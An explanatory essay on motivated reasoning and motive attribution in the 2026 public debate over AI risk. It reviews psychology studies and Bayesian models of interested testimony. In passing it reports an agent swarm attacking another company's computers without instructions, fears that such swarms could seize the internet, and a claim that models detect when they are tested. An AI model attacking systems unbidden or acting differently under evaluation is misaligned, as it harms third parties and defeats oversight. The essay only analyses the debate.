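# Motivated reasoning and framing in public debate about AI risk and benefit

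## The dispute over motives and the terms it uses

Developers and many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cure diseases and raise incomes, and many of them also think it could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that kills everyone. People who disagree about these predictions argue over both the evidence and each other's motives. Critics of AI companies often believe that the companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful or to burden smaller rivals with rules. Defenders of fast development suspect safety campaigners of wanting donations and influence, and campaigners answer that investors promise cures because they want to avoid regulation. Explaining what people say by what they stand to gain or want to be true is called motive attribution.

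Some of these explanations are surely right, but they are very easy to produce. Almost everyone prominent in the debate has money, reputation or a life's work that depends on one outcome, so anyone who treats a visible motive as a refutation would have to reject the arguments of almost everyone prominent in it. The autumn of 2026 is a useful example because, within about ten weeks, the same few events persuaded different observers of opposite motives.

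### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

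Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

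Sceptics had long seen such warnings from AI companies as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and Coxon denied in the thread that his was a "marketing stunt". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that the fear was heartfelt but read the resignation as a media operation by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much measurable good as possible and counts AI among the gravest dangers. He relied mostly on Coxon's biography, citing a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics and a reported scholarship from a foundation that funds the movement. This evidence shows that Coxon's convictions predate his career in AI, but not that anyone else planned his exit. Goertzel also repeated the report that Coxon left two months before his equity vested, meaning before his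 shares in the company became his to keep, which an admirer would emphasize.

Four days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. Since the summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the whole internet. The plan had three steps:

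1. Every company at the frontier of AI gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether models and training methods are sound. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally awkward for competitors and needs government support.
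3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Pacing, in this scheme, does not mean halting. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A suspicious reader can take that phrase as evidence of a commercial motive, and a sympathetic one can take it as a condition for getting rivals to agree. Amodei had already criticised the slowness of political institutions in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he likened them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a day to say hello.

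Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed within days, and so did Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. Altman said that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that this was worth the drawbacks. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Huamani (2026) also recorded the dissenters in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted no new laws.

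In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political writer Dave Karpf (2026) observed that readers will find responsible leadership in Amodei's essay if they trust him and more hucksterism if they think he is a huckster. Karpf believed that Amodei meant what he wrote, and did not think the same of Altman or Musk, but still concluded that the essay's proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) listed the motives that cynics attribute to the companies (hype, distraction from present harms, and rules that shut out competitors) and called every one of these stories clearly false.

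Huang's motives for dissenting were also questioned. On 15 September, at a conference in San Francisco where Amodei and Altman also spoke, Huang described safety as an engineering problem. He said that a company that doubts its system should hold it back and fix it, and that the rest of the industry has no reason to slow down. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips AI runs on. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, asked how the boom's biggest winner could tolerate customers who use up chips more slowly. The question is fair, though Zuckerberg, whose company Meta buys those chips, took much the same position.

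President Trump went further than either of them. On 14 September, as stocks slipped on the prospect of a slower build-out, he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. People who suspect the companies of wanting rules that hurt only their rivals can answer that the leaders don't expect to go bankrupt. Trump and those critics both distrusted the warnings, but they disagreed about what the warnings would do to the companies. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, and his podcast co-hosts offered a third account, suggesting a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) questioned Trump's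 own motives, attributing his outburst to a sense that the AI boom was his and that the safety revolt was an attempt to deny him his place in history.

In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed of development, to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving itself, and would pace the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and he could now cite a White House accord that recommended similar steps. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

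On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had offered 980 million of them at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its value at the close at roughly $1.75 trillion. Two months earlier, Karpf had concluded from the plan to list that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, wrote that the company wanted Wall Street's money without giving investors much say in how it is run. Someone who trusts Amodei can see the same arrangement as protecting the company's safety work from its shareholders. Anthropic also had an ordinary financial reason to list. It was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and had signed deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years,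 as Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, and selling shares raises money without adding debt. Amodei's own theory is that a careful company influences its competitors to adopt better practices, and has more influence when it leads the field. He admits that leading also speeds up the field.

### Motivated reasoning, lying, strategy and values

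Many of these accusations treat the accused as a liar. A milder and probably more common possibility is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered, usually without the reasoner noticing, toward a conclusion the reasoner wants. The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, whose *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to think longer and more carefully. A person with a directional goal wants one particular answer and searches memory for the facts and rules of inference that favour it.

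Accusers tend to forget that, in Kunda's account, people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that seems good enough to convince a neutral observer. Once they have built that case, they feel objective. Kunda had shown the pattern in an earlier experiment in which men and women read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way.

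In their 2016 review *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich describe the mechanism as a switch between two questions. People ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Both questions can lead to honest research and real evidence, which is why the bias is so hard to see in oneself. It is also hard to see in others. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in a 2020 review that in many studies of political reasoning, researchers cannot distinguish the effect of a wish from that of a prior belief, since someone who already has reasons to think a claim false will also reasonably demand more evidence for it. The caffeine study had the men as a comparison group, which is missing from a quarrel on social media.

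Money is only one source of directional goals. A researcher may want their twenty years of work to have been harmless, and a campaigner may want the danger to be large enough to justify the sacrifices made to fight it. A critic who has spent a decade calling a technology worthless has a stake in its failure.

Lying and strategic argument can both look like motivated reasoning. Lying is asserting what one believes to be false, so a person whose wishes have led them to sincerely believe something wrong is not lying when they say it. A strategic argument is one that a speaker knowingly chooses for its effect on an audience, whether or not they think it is the best argument. For example, a campaigner whose main fear is human extinction might talk about electricity bills at a town meeting about a data centre, because voters care about bills. Everything the campaigner says may be true and sincere,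 but the audience has not heard the campaigner's main reason, and refuting the point about bills would not change the campaigner's mind.

People can also disagree honestly about values, as Coxon and Amodei do. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", yet Amodei went on building AI while Coxon left the industry. They differ partly over what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and partly over who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Coxon held that private companies should not make that decision alone. Two people could share every forecast and still disagree on the second question, without bias or bad faith on either side.

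An outsider usually cannot tell these explanations apart from one remark. When the head of a chip company says that AI needs no new laws, he may not believe it, or he may have chosen the reason he expects engineers to like. Perhaps years of rising sales have made a weak argument feel strong to him. Or he may place a high value on what fast progress would bring. The same explanations could apply to the head of an AI company who says that frontier AI development needs pacing.

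### Framing and forgone benefit

Framing is the choice of how to present a matter, and a framing effect is a change in judgement caused by the presentation rather than by new facts. For example, a shopper may prefer minced beef labelled "80% lean" to the same beef labelled "20% fat". In the autumn's debate, Amodei wrote of "pacing", newspapers of a "slowdown" and Bernie Sanders, a senator who wanted a ban on superintelligence, of a pause. Each word suggests a different future for the industry, but the policies differed too, so it is hard to say how much the wording itself affects judgement. Researchers can measure that only by keeping the policy the same and changing the word.

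Some disputes that seem to be about framing also involve a factual claim. In the sequel, Amodei objected to the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. Whatever metaphor people use, it is a factual question whether the odds are fixed or whether careful builders and good laws can greatly reduce them.

A forgone benefit, or cost of delay, is a good that would have existed if someone had built or released a technology sooner. If a town opens a bridge two years late, people who took the longer route in the meantime never get those hours back, and the loss is easy to overlook because they never receive a bill for it. In the first essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, the extra year or two he wants for safety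 could lead to many deaths. That depends on which work slows down, since the cures might come from models that already exist. The loss is easy to leave out of the argument because the people who would bear it cannot know who they are. It is also easy to exaggerate because any estimate of it depends on benefits that have not arrived yet.

### Four questions to keep apart

Amodei claims that a swarm of agents might seize the internet within a year. A reader can ask whether this is true, why he is saying it, how he has worded it, and what might be lost by acting on it. Whether it is true depends on how fast AI's abilities grow and how strong the world's computer defences are, not on Anthropic's share price, though the company's listing is relevant to his motives. His wording includes calling the July swarm a "fanatically devoted collective", which is more frightening than "a group of programs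 that shared a goal". Acting on the claim could delay medicines, reduce revenue and, for Trump, put the American lead over China at risk.

Most of the bad arguments that autumn answered one of these questions and treated the answer as if it settled another. Pleasing China would be a drawback of a slowdown, but it would not make the danger a hoax. Coxon's decision to give up his equity is a reason to think he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. A company can also warn of a danger because it profits from the warning and still be right.

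Karpf mostly kept the questions separate. He granted that Amodei was sincere, then asked who would pay the embedded evaluators and whether people hoping for a job at Anthropic would ever report against it without government backing. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Motives do matter when readers have to take someone's word for a claim they can't check, which happens often with unreleased models inside private companies.

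## How people infer motives and where they go wrong

Listeners can't observe a speaker's motives, so they guess them from what the speaker says, what the speaker stands to gain and how people in that position usually behave. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades and found that the wrong ones are mostly too cynical. People tend to see more selfishness, bias and hostility in others than in themselves, and in some experiments they saw more than was there. Most of this research isn't about AI, and its participants were spouses, students, airport travellers and voters, so applying it to chief executives takes some extrapolation.

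### Naive cynicism

Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, used the term naive cynicism for the habit of expecting other people's judgements to be more self-serving than they are. They studied married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players. Participants divided up responsibility for good and bad things they had done jointly, and predicted how the others would divide it. A self-serving husband, for example, would claim most of the credit for a tidy house and little of the blame for arguments. Spouses expected roughly this of each other, but according to PsyBlog's *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, their actual answers came out about even, with people admitting to causing some of the bad events as well as some of the good ones.

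The cynical expectation has some basis, because earlier experiments had found that the shares of joint work spouses claim add up to more than 100%. But people also remember their own efforts better than their partner's, which can lead them to claim too much blame as well as too much credit. A naive cynic attributes the overclaiming to vanity rather than to memory.

A 2010 study in Japan found the same expectation when 38 undergraduates and their dating partners predicted each other's answers. The sample was small, but a closely related finding provides stronger support. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how much self-interest affects others' attitudes and plans. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of their studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, comparing what participants said about themselves with what they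 predicted of other people. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect others' willingness to give blood, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in both countries. They also overestimated how much smoking determines people's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 standard deviations in the United States and 0.84 in Britain.

These studies measured what people said they would do, and people may understate how much money influences them. The stakes were also tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Someone who assumes that opinions follow money is presumably wrong less often about a founder with billions in shares than about a smoker, but a blood donation study cannot show how much less often. It does show that "he would say that, wouldn't he" is a prediction about behaviour, and that ordinary people make such predictions badly. In *Naïve Cynicism*, Benforado and Hanson (2008)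 applied the idea to policy debates and blamed this cynicism for keeping false perceptions alive.

### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to think oneself less prone to bias than other people. In the first study in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases and rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. One of the eight biases was letting self-interest influence one's view of the greater good, which is close to what people in the AI debate accuse each other of.

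Stanford students may think they reason better than the average American, and they may be right, so the next year's class of 30 compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap was smaller, with students rating their own bias at 5.05 and their classmates' at 5.85. Taken singly, only four of the eight biases showed a reliable difference, and self-interest was not among them. A third survey, of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport, again found that people thought themselves less biased than those around them.

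Explaining the bias to people did little to make them see it in themselves. Ninety-one students compared themselves with their peers on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 conceded that they would score lower on an objective measure. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and some thought they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right, since a fair number of people really are better than average, but far too few to justify the group's confidence.

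The last experiment most closely resembles a public dispute. Twenty pairs of students took a sham test of "social intelligence", after which the experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the supposed winner thought the test more valid than the supposed loser did. Members of these pairs then rated how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On a seven-point scale, they rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from the winners, who attributed the losers' complaints to disappointment but considered their own approval fair. The subgroup is very small, so this is only weak evidence, but it may be relevant when a successful company attributes criticism to envy.

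The main finding held up in a 2021 replication of Pronin and colleagues, which used 45 students in Hong Kong and two American samples of 303 and 621. Participants rated themselves less biased than others, by about one standard deviation across the pooled samples. In the largest sample, only 109 of the 621 people admitted to having overrated themselves. The larger samples also showed a smaller gap (0.34 standard deviations) for failings that people notice in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. Pronin and colleagues had found no gap for these failings and had taken this as a sign that the blind spot comes from being unaware of one's biases, but their studies were probably too small to detect it.

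Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, traced the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from one's own. People who feel that they see a matter as it is need some explanation for why others see it differently, and bias is a convenient one. On this account, they infer the motive after they notice the disagreement.

People with this blind spot can still be right about other people's bias. Doctors, for instance, tend to think that gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues but not themselves, and they may well be right about the colleagues. Similarly, a critic can be right that revenue affects an AI company's judgement but wrong to think that a career of criticising the company has no such effect on their own. Most of these studies compare how people see themselves with how they see an average or typical person.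 Psychologists know less about how people judge the bias of familiar individuals whom they strongly like or dislike, as noted in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026). The findings may therefore not apply to judgements of Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who are familiar figures to anyone who follows AI.

### Love on one side and hate on the other

Group membership also affects how people judge motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people on opposite sides of a conflict why each side fights. In the American study, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated how much a party is motivated by love (empathy, compassion and kindness towards its own members) and by hate (dislike, indifference and hatred towards its opponents). Half rated their own party and half rated the other. In two other studies, representative samples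 of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians said why people on each side supported attacks across the Gaza border. The averages were as follows.

| Who judged, and on what scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (1–7) | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis (1–4) | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians (1–4) | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

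All three groups attributed more love than hate to their own side and more hate than love to the other, a pattern Waytz and colleagues named the motive attribution asymmetry. At least some of these judgements must be wrong, because two opposing sides cannot each be the only one fighting mainly out of love. However, the researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers rather than a proven error. The Palestinian answers fit the pattern less closely, because Palestinians named hatred as a motive of their own side almost as readily as love.

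In a fourth study, of 498 Israelis, those with a more lopsided view of Palestinian motives tended to be less willing to negotiate. The correlation was modest (−0.23) and doesn't show whether the view causes the unwillingness or the reverse.

The fifth study tested a way to shrink the asymmetry. Another 331 Democrats and Republicans rated their own party's motives and then the opposing party's. Before rating their opponents, some learned that they could win $12 for judging the other party's motives accurately. People who didn't get this offer rated the opposing party 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while those who did rated it 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love, reversing the usual pattern. This is a surprisingly large change for $12, and it suggests that people can read their opponents more charitably when they have a reason to try.

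However, the researchers told participants that they would compare the ratings with the opposing party's own answers, so a participant could try to earn the money by predicting what opponents say about themselves, without believing it. But the offer of money also made people slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement, which simply predicting opponents' answers would not do. It did not make them significantly more willing to negotiate.

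Waytz and colleagues found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in their first study, but only 19% of that sample (about 54 people) were Republicans, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The asymmetry appeared in all their studies, which covered three populations and used online, telephone and face-to-face questions. However, repetitions by the original team are weaker evidence than a replication by outside researchers.

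No one in these studies judged a commercial motive, either, though people who argue about AI accuse their opponents of greed or vanity more often than of hatred. It's a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the same thing happens with conscience and profit. A safety campaigner, for example, would see concern for humanity in an ally's resignation and a sales pitch in a company's warning.

### Misreading figures about AI

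*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) offers more direct evidence that attitudes to AI distort how people read information about it. It reports two online experiments in Germany, with 1,692 and 2,464 adults. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then read a small table of results from an invented evaluation and chose which of two procedures had done better. One version compared two ways of issuing residents' parking permits and contained the first two columns of figures below. Participants had to work out the percentages themselves.

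| Who processed the applications | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 | 83% |

A hasty reader of the table will pick the clerks because they have far more satisfied applicants, but the AI has the higher share. Other participants saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so the clerks had the higher share. A control group saw the figures with neutral labels (Municipality A and Municipality B), which gave nobody a reason to prefer either answer. The second experiment used tables of the same design about the safety of self-driving cars and about predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

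Attitudes to AI made no difference to how well people read the parking table when its labels were neutral, but they made a large difference when "AI" appeared on one of the rows. Compared with the control group, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it strongly suited their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly contradicted them. The results for self-driving cars were similar. For reoffending, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them more accurate.

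Wanting stricter regulation mattered less. It had hardly any effect in the parking case and a clear effect only for reoffending, where an unwelcome result lowered the chance of a correct answer by up to 15 percentage points. This finding is shaky because answers to the regulation questions were not consistent with each other, so Hemesath and Tepe used only one question in the main analysis. The effects were stronger when they tried another.

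The 20-point figure describes people at the ends of the attitude scale, not a typical German. The tables were hard for everyone, and participants answered the parking question correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The main estimates combine tables in which AI did better with those in which it did worse, so they don't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics misread more. Hemesath and Tepe also had to drop a fourth case, about detecting tumours, because they had mixed up labels and values in two of the tables. The experiment tested ordinary citizens on invented figures. Experts may do better because they are good with numbers, or worse because they have a greater stake in the answer.

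### Bias or a reasonable prior belief?

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand objected to studies of political reasoning on the grounds that prior beliefs can produce the same pattern as a desire to reach a particular conclusion. The same objection could apply to results like these.

A made-up example shows how far this can go. Two people read an evaluation that found an AI system worse than human clerks. Beforehand, an enthusiast was 90% sure that the AI was better and a sceptic was 90% sure that it was worse. Neither knows the evaluators. Both think it equally likely that the evaluators are competent (and reach the right verdict nine times in ten) or useless (and might as well toss a coin). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, now gives these results:

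- The enthusiast's trust in the evaluators should fall from 50% to about 26%, because competent evaluators would probably have found the AI better.
- The sceptic's trust in them should rise from 50% to about 62%.
- The enthusiast should still be about 79% sure that the AI is better.

The enthusiast who calls the study shoddy and the sceptic who praises it have both followed the same rule, which doesn't depend on what either wants to be true. To an outsider, though, each seems to be judging the study by whether they welcome its result.

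This objection applies only partly to the German experiment. Finding the larger of two shares is arithmetic, and a prior belief about AI should not change the answer. But participants had to choose whether self-driving or conventional cars "are more reliable", and a sensible person might answer that from everything they know about cars, not only from the table. The parking options concerned only how applicants had rated the service, and the effect there was about as strong, so loose wording is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

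The attitude scale poses a harder problem because it mixes hopes with expectations. It covers feelings such as excitement and discomfort, but also beliefs about how useful AI is and how often it makes errors. Someone who expects clerks to beat AI might glance at the parking table, see the bigger number next to the clerks and stop. Someone who expects AI to win might be surprised by that number, check the arithmetic and get the right answer. That would produce the German result even if nobody cared which side won.

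Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge part of this. They discuss a 2024 model by Andrew Little that combines the two explanations. In it, people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule but sometimes reject a piece of evidence outright because it would lead them to a less pleasant belief. To test how much depends on trust, Hemesath and Tepe suggest varying the supposed source of the figures, for example by attributing them to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank. Separating hope from expectation would require studying people whose hopes and expectations differ, such as a researcher who badly wants AI to be safe but expects that it won't be.

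The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's attitudes to AI affect how they read simple facts about it, but weaker evidence that the cause is what they want to be true. The difference matters in an argument because someone with a strong prior belief should change their mind as evidence accumulates from sources they trust, while someone protecting a wish will keep finding fault with the evidence. Telling the two apart usually requires watching how a person responds to several rounds of evidence.

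### Signs that a reading of a motive comes from the observer's side

The signs below suggest that an accuser would have made the accusation whatever the evidence was. They don't refute the accusation, because partisans sometimes guess motives correctly.

- The accuser explains the same act differently when an ally does it. If giving up shares proves that a whistleblower is sincere, it should also count in favour of an opponent who gives up shares.
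- The disagreement is the only evidence of bias. "Nobody could honestly believe that" reports how sure the accuser is and contains nothing about the accused.
- Opposite acts lead to the same verdict. Some observers would see greed if a company called for slower development and greed again if it refused.
- The accuser lists the opponents' financial interests in detail but mentions no interest of their own, such as a book, a grant or a reputation for having been right.
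- The accuser can't describe the opponents' motives in words that the opponents would accept. The people in the $12 experiment had to attempt roughly this, and their ratings became much kinder.
- Unflattering rumours about opponents pass without a check, while similar rumours about allies need documents.

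## How much a speaker's interest should change your mind

Suppose a company does profit from its warnings, as an accuser claims. That interest should matter a great deal when the company asks people to take its word for something, but if it gives an argument they can check, they can do so without knowing who made it.

### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false solely by its origin. *Arguments X*, a textbook chapter from Indiana University, gives two examples. One person rejects a Wall Street Journal report that lower taxes boost growth because they think the paper always repeats what Republicans want. Another rejects a National Public Radio report that lower taxes increase inequality because they think the broadcaster has a liberal bias. An ad hominem argument similarly rejects a claim because of the person making it. *Why There Is No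 Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006) notes that logic textbooks call such an argument circumstantial when it alleges a selfish motive or a dogmatic bias.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis imagined doing his accounts and finding that he had a large balance at the bank. A sceptic who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's psychology can't show whether it is right. It makes sense to ask whether a wish for money led him astray only if the sum is wrong. Lewis complained that people had stopped making this kind of check. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he described how they assume that an opponent is wrong and then busily explain "how he became so silly", a habit he named Bulverism after an imaginary inventor. Bulverists credit only themselves with reasons, but a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes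 Lewis's further point that all beliefs have causes and some of these causes are reasons.

The philosopher Douglas Walton used "circumstantial ad hominem" more narrowly, for attacks that point to a mismatch between what people say and what they do. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he discusses a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. A child who answers "you smoke yourself" has a fair point if the aim is only to question the parent's sincerity. The child commits a fallacy by dismissing the whole argument, since the parent may have good medical evidence. The parent can also explain the mismatch by saying that nicotine is addictive, which is another reason not to start.

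Researchers at AI companies often hear that nobody who really feared AI would build it. Many reply that their rivals would build it anyway. That reply may be self-serving, but even a bad reply damages only the researchers' credibility, not any evidence of danger that others can check. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) examines a related attack, the claim that someone's situation makes it inappropriate for them to hold a view at all. In the AI debate, people direct this attack at company employees because of their pay, and at philosophers because they have never trained a model.

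A speaker's credibility matters when listeners can't check an argument's premises. People normally have some reason to believe what others tell them, but Bondy points out in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments* (2016) that a vested interest weakens that reason. A listener with no other information about the premises may then reasonably doubt them.

Most public statements about AI mix claims that outsiders can check with claims that they can't. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that AI models know when someone is testing them. Outside researchers can investigate that claim on any released model. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Outsiders depend on the word of people inside the company for that.

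Even when listeners can check every premise, they have one legitimate reason to consider a speaker's motives. A speaker with an interest may state only true facts and leave out the inconvenient ones, and listeners who know of that interest can tell where to look for omissions.

### Putting numbers on a motive

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a speaker's interest should weaken their testimony. The listener first has to estimate how often the speaker would give a warning if there were a danger and how often if there were none. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI systems of some kind, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A listener can't inspect them, but hears an expert warn about one.

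A disinterested expert gives warnings for 90% of the dangerous systems and, by honest mistake, for 10% of the safe ones. An expert who gains from alarm gives warnings for the same share of dangerous systems, but for 60% of the safe ones. A third expert gives warnings for every system, safe or dangerous.

| Expert | Warnings about dangerous systems | Warnings about safe systems | Chance of danger after a warning |
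|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| Gains from alarm | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 14% |
| Always warns | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |

Statisticians summarise the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 9 for the disinterested expert (0.9 divided by 0.1), 1.5 for the expert who gains from alarm and 1 for the expert who always warns. Evidence with a ratio of 1 gives the listener no reason to change their estimate, which stays at 10%.

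The chance of danger never drops below 10% in the table. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the expert warned more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones. A company might do this by raising alarms about its rivals' harmless products and hiding the dangers of its own, but an accuser would need evidence of that beyond the fact that the company makes money.

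This is easy to miss because learning about a motive often does lower a listener's estimate. A listener who thought the expert was disinterested would have raised their estimate to 50%, and should lower it to 14% on learning about her stake. This drop only cancels most of the increase caused by the warning, but it can feel like evidence that the system is safe.

The expert who gains from alarm is more informative when she does not warn. She stays silent about 10 of the dangerous systems and 360 of the safe ones, so her silence should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 3%. Stock analysts in the 1990s had the opposite bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and by 50 to 1 at its end. Of the 16 analysts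 who followed the energy company Enron, 11 still rated it a buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Investors could therefore learn very little from a "buy" recommendation by such analysts, but would have had good reason to take a "sell" seriously.

Several experts with a stake in the question can together provide strong evidence if they judge independently. A second expert with the same likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the listener's probability from 14% to 20%, and ten such experts in total would raise it from the original 10% to about 87%. But ten colleagues who share an employer, talk to each other and rely on the same test results are not independent, and a listener who treats them as if they were will end up far too confident.

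In practice, people mostly disagree about the 60%, such as whether the head of an AI company would issue the same warnings if there were no danger. A motive doesn't settle this, since people with millions at stake may still say only what they believe. The speaker's record is better evidence, especially any earlier warnings about systems that turned out to be harmless.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk from an interested party can still carry rough information, as long as the speaker and the listener want partly the same thing.

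In a simple model, the danger of an AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company researcher knows the value, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the researcher wants one that is 0.1 stricter. If the regulator believed the researcher's exact figures, the researcher would add 0.1 to each. The regulator would learn to subtract it, the researcher would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

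A less precise report can still be credible. Suppose the researcher reports "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the regulator sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the true danger is 0.2, the researcher wants a rule of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the researcher truthfully reports "low".

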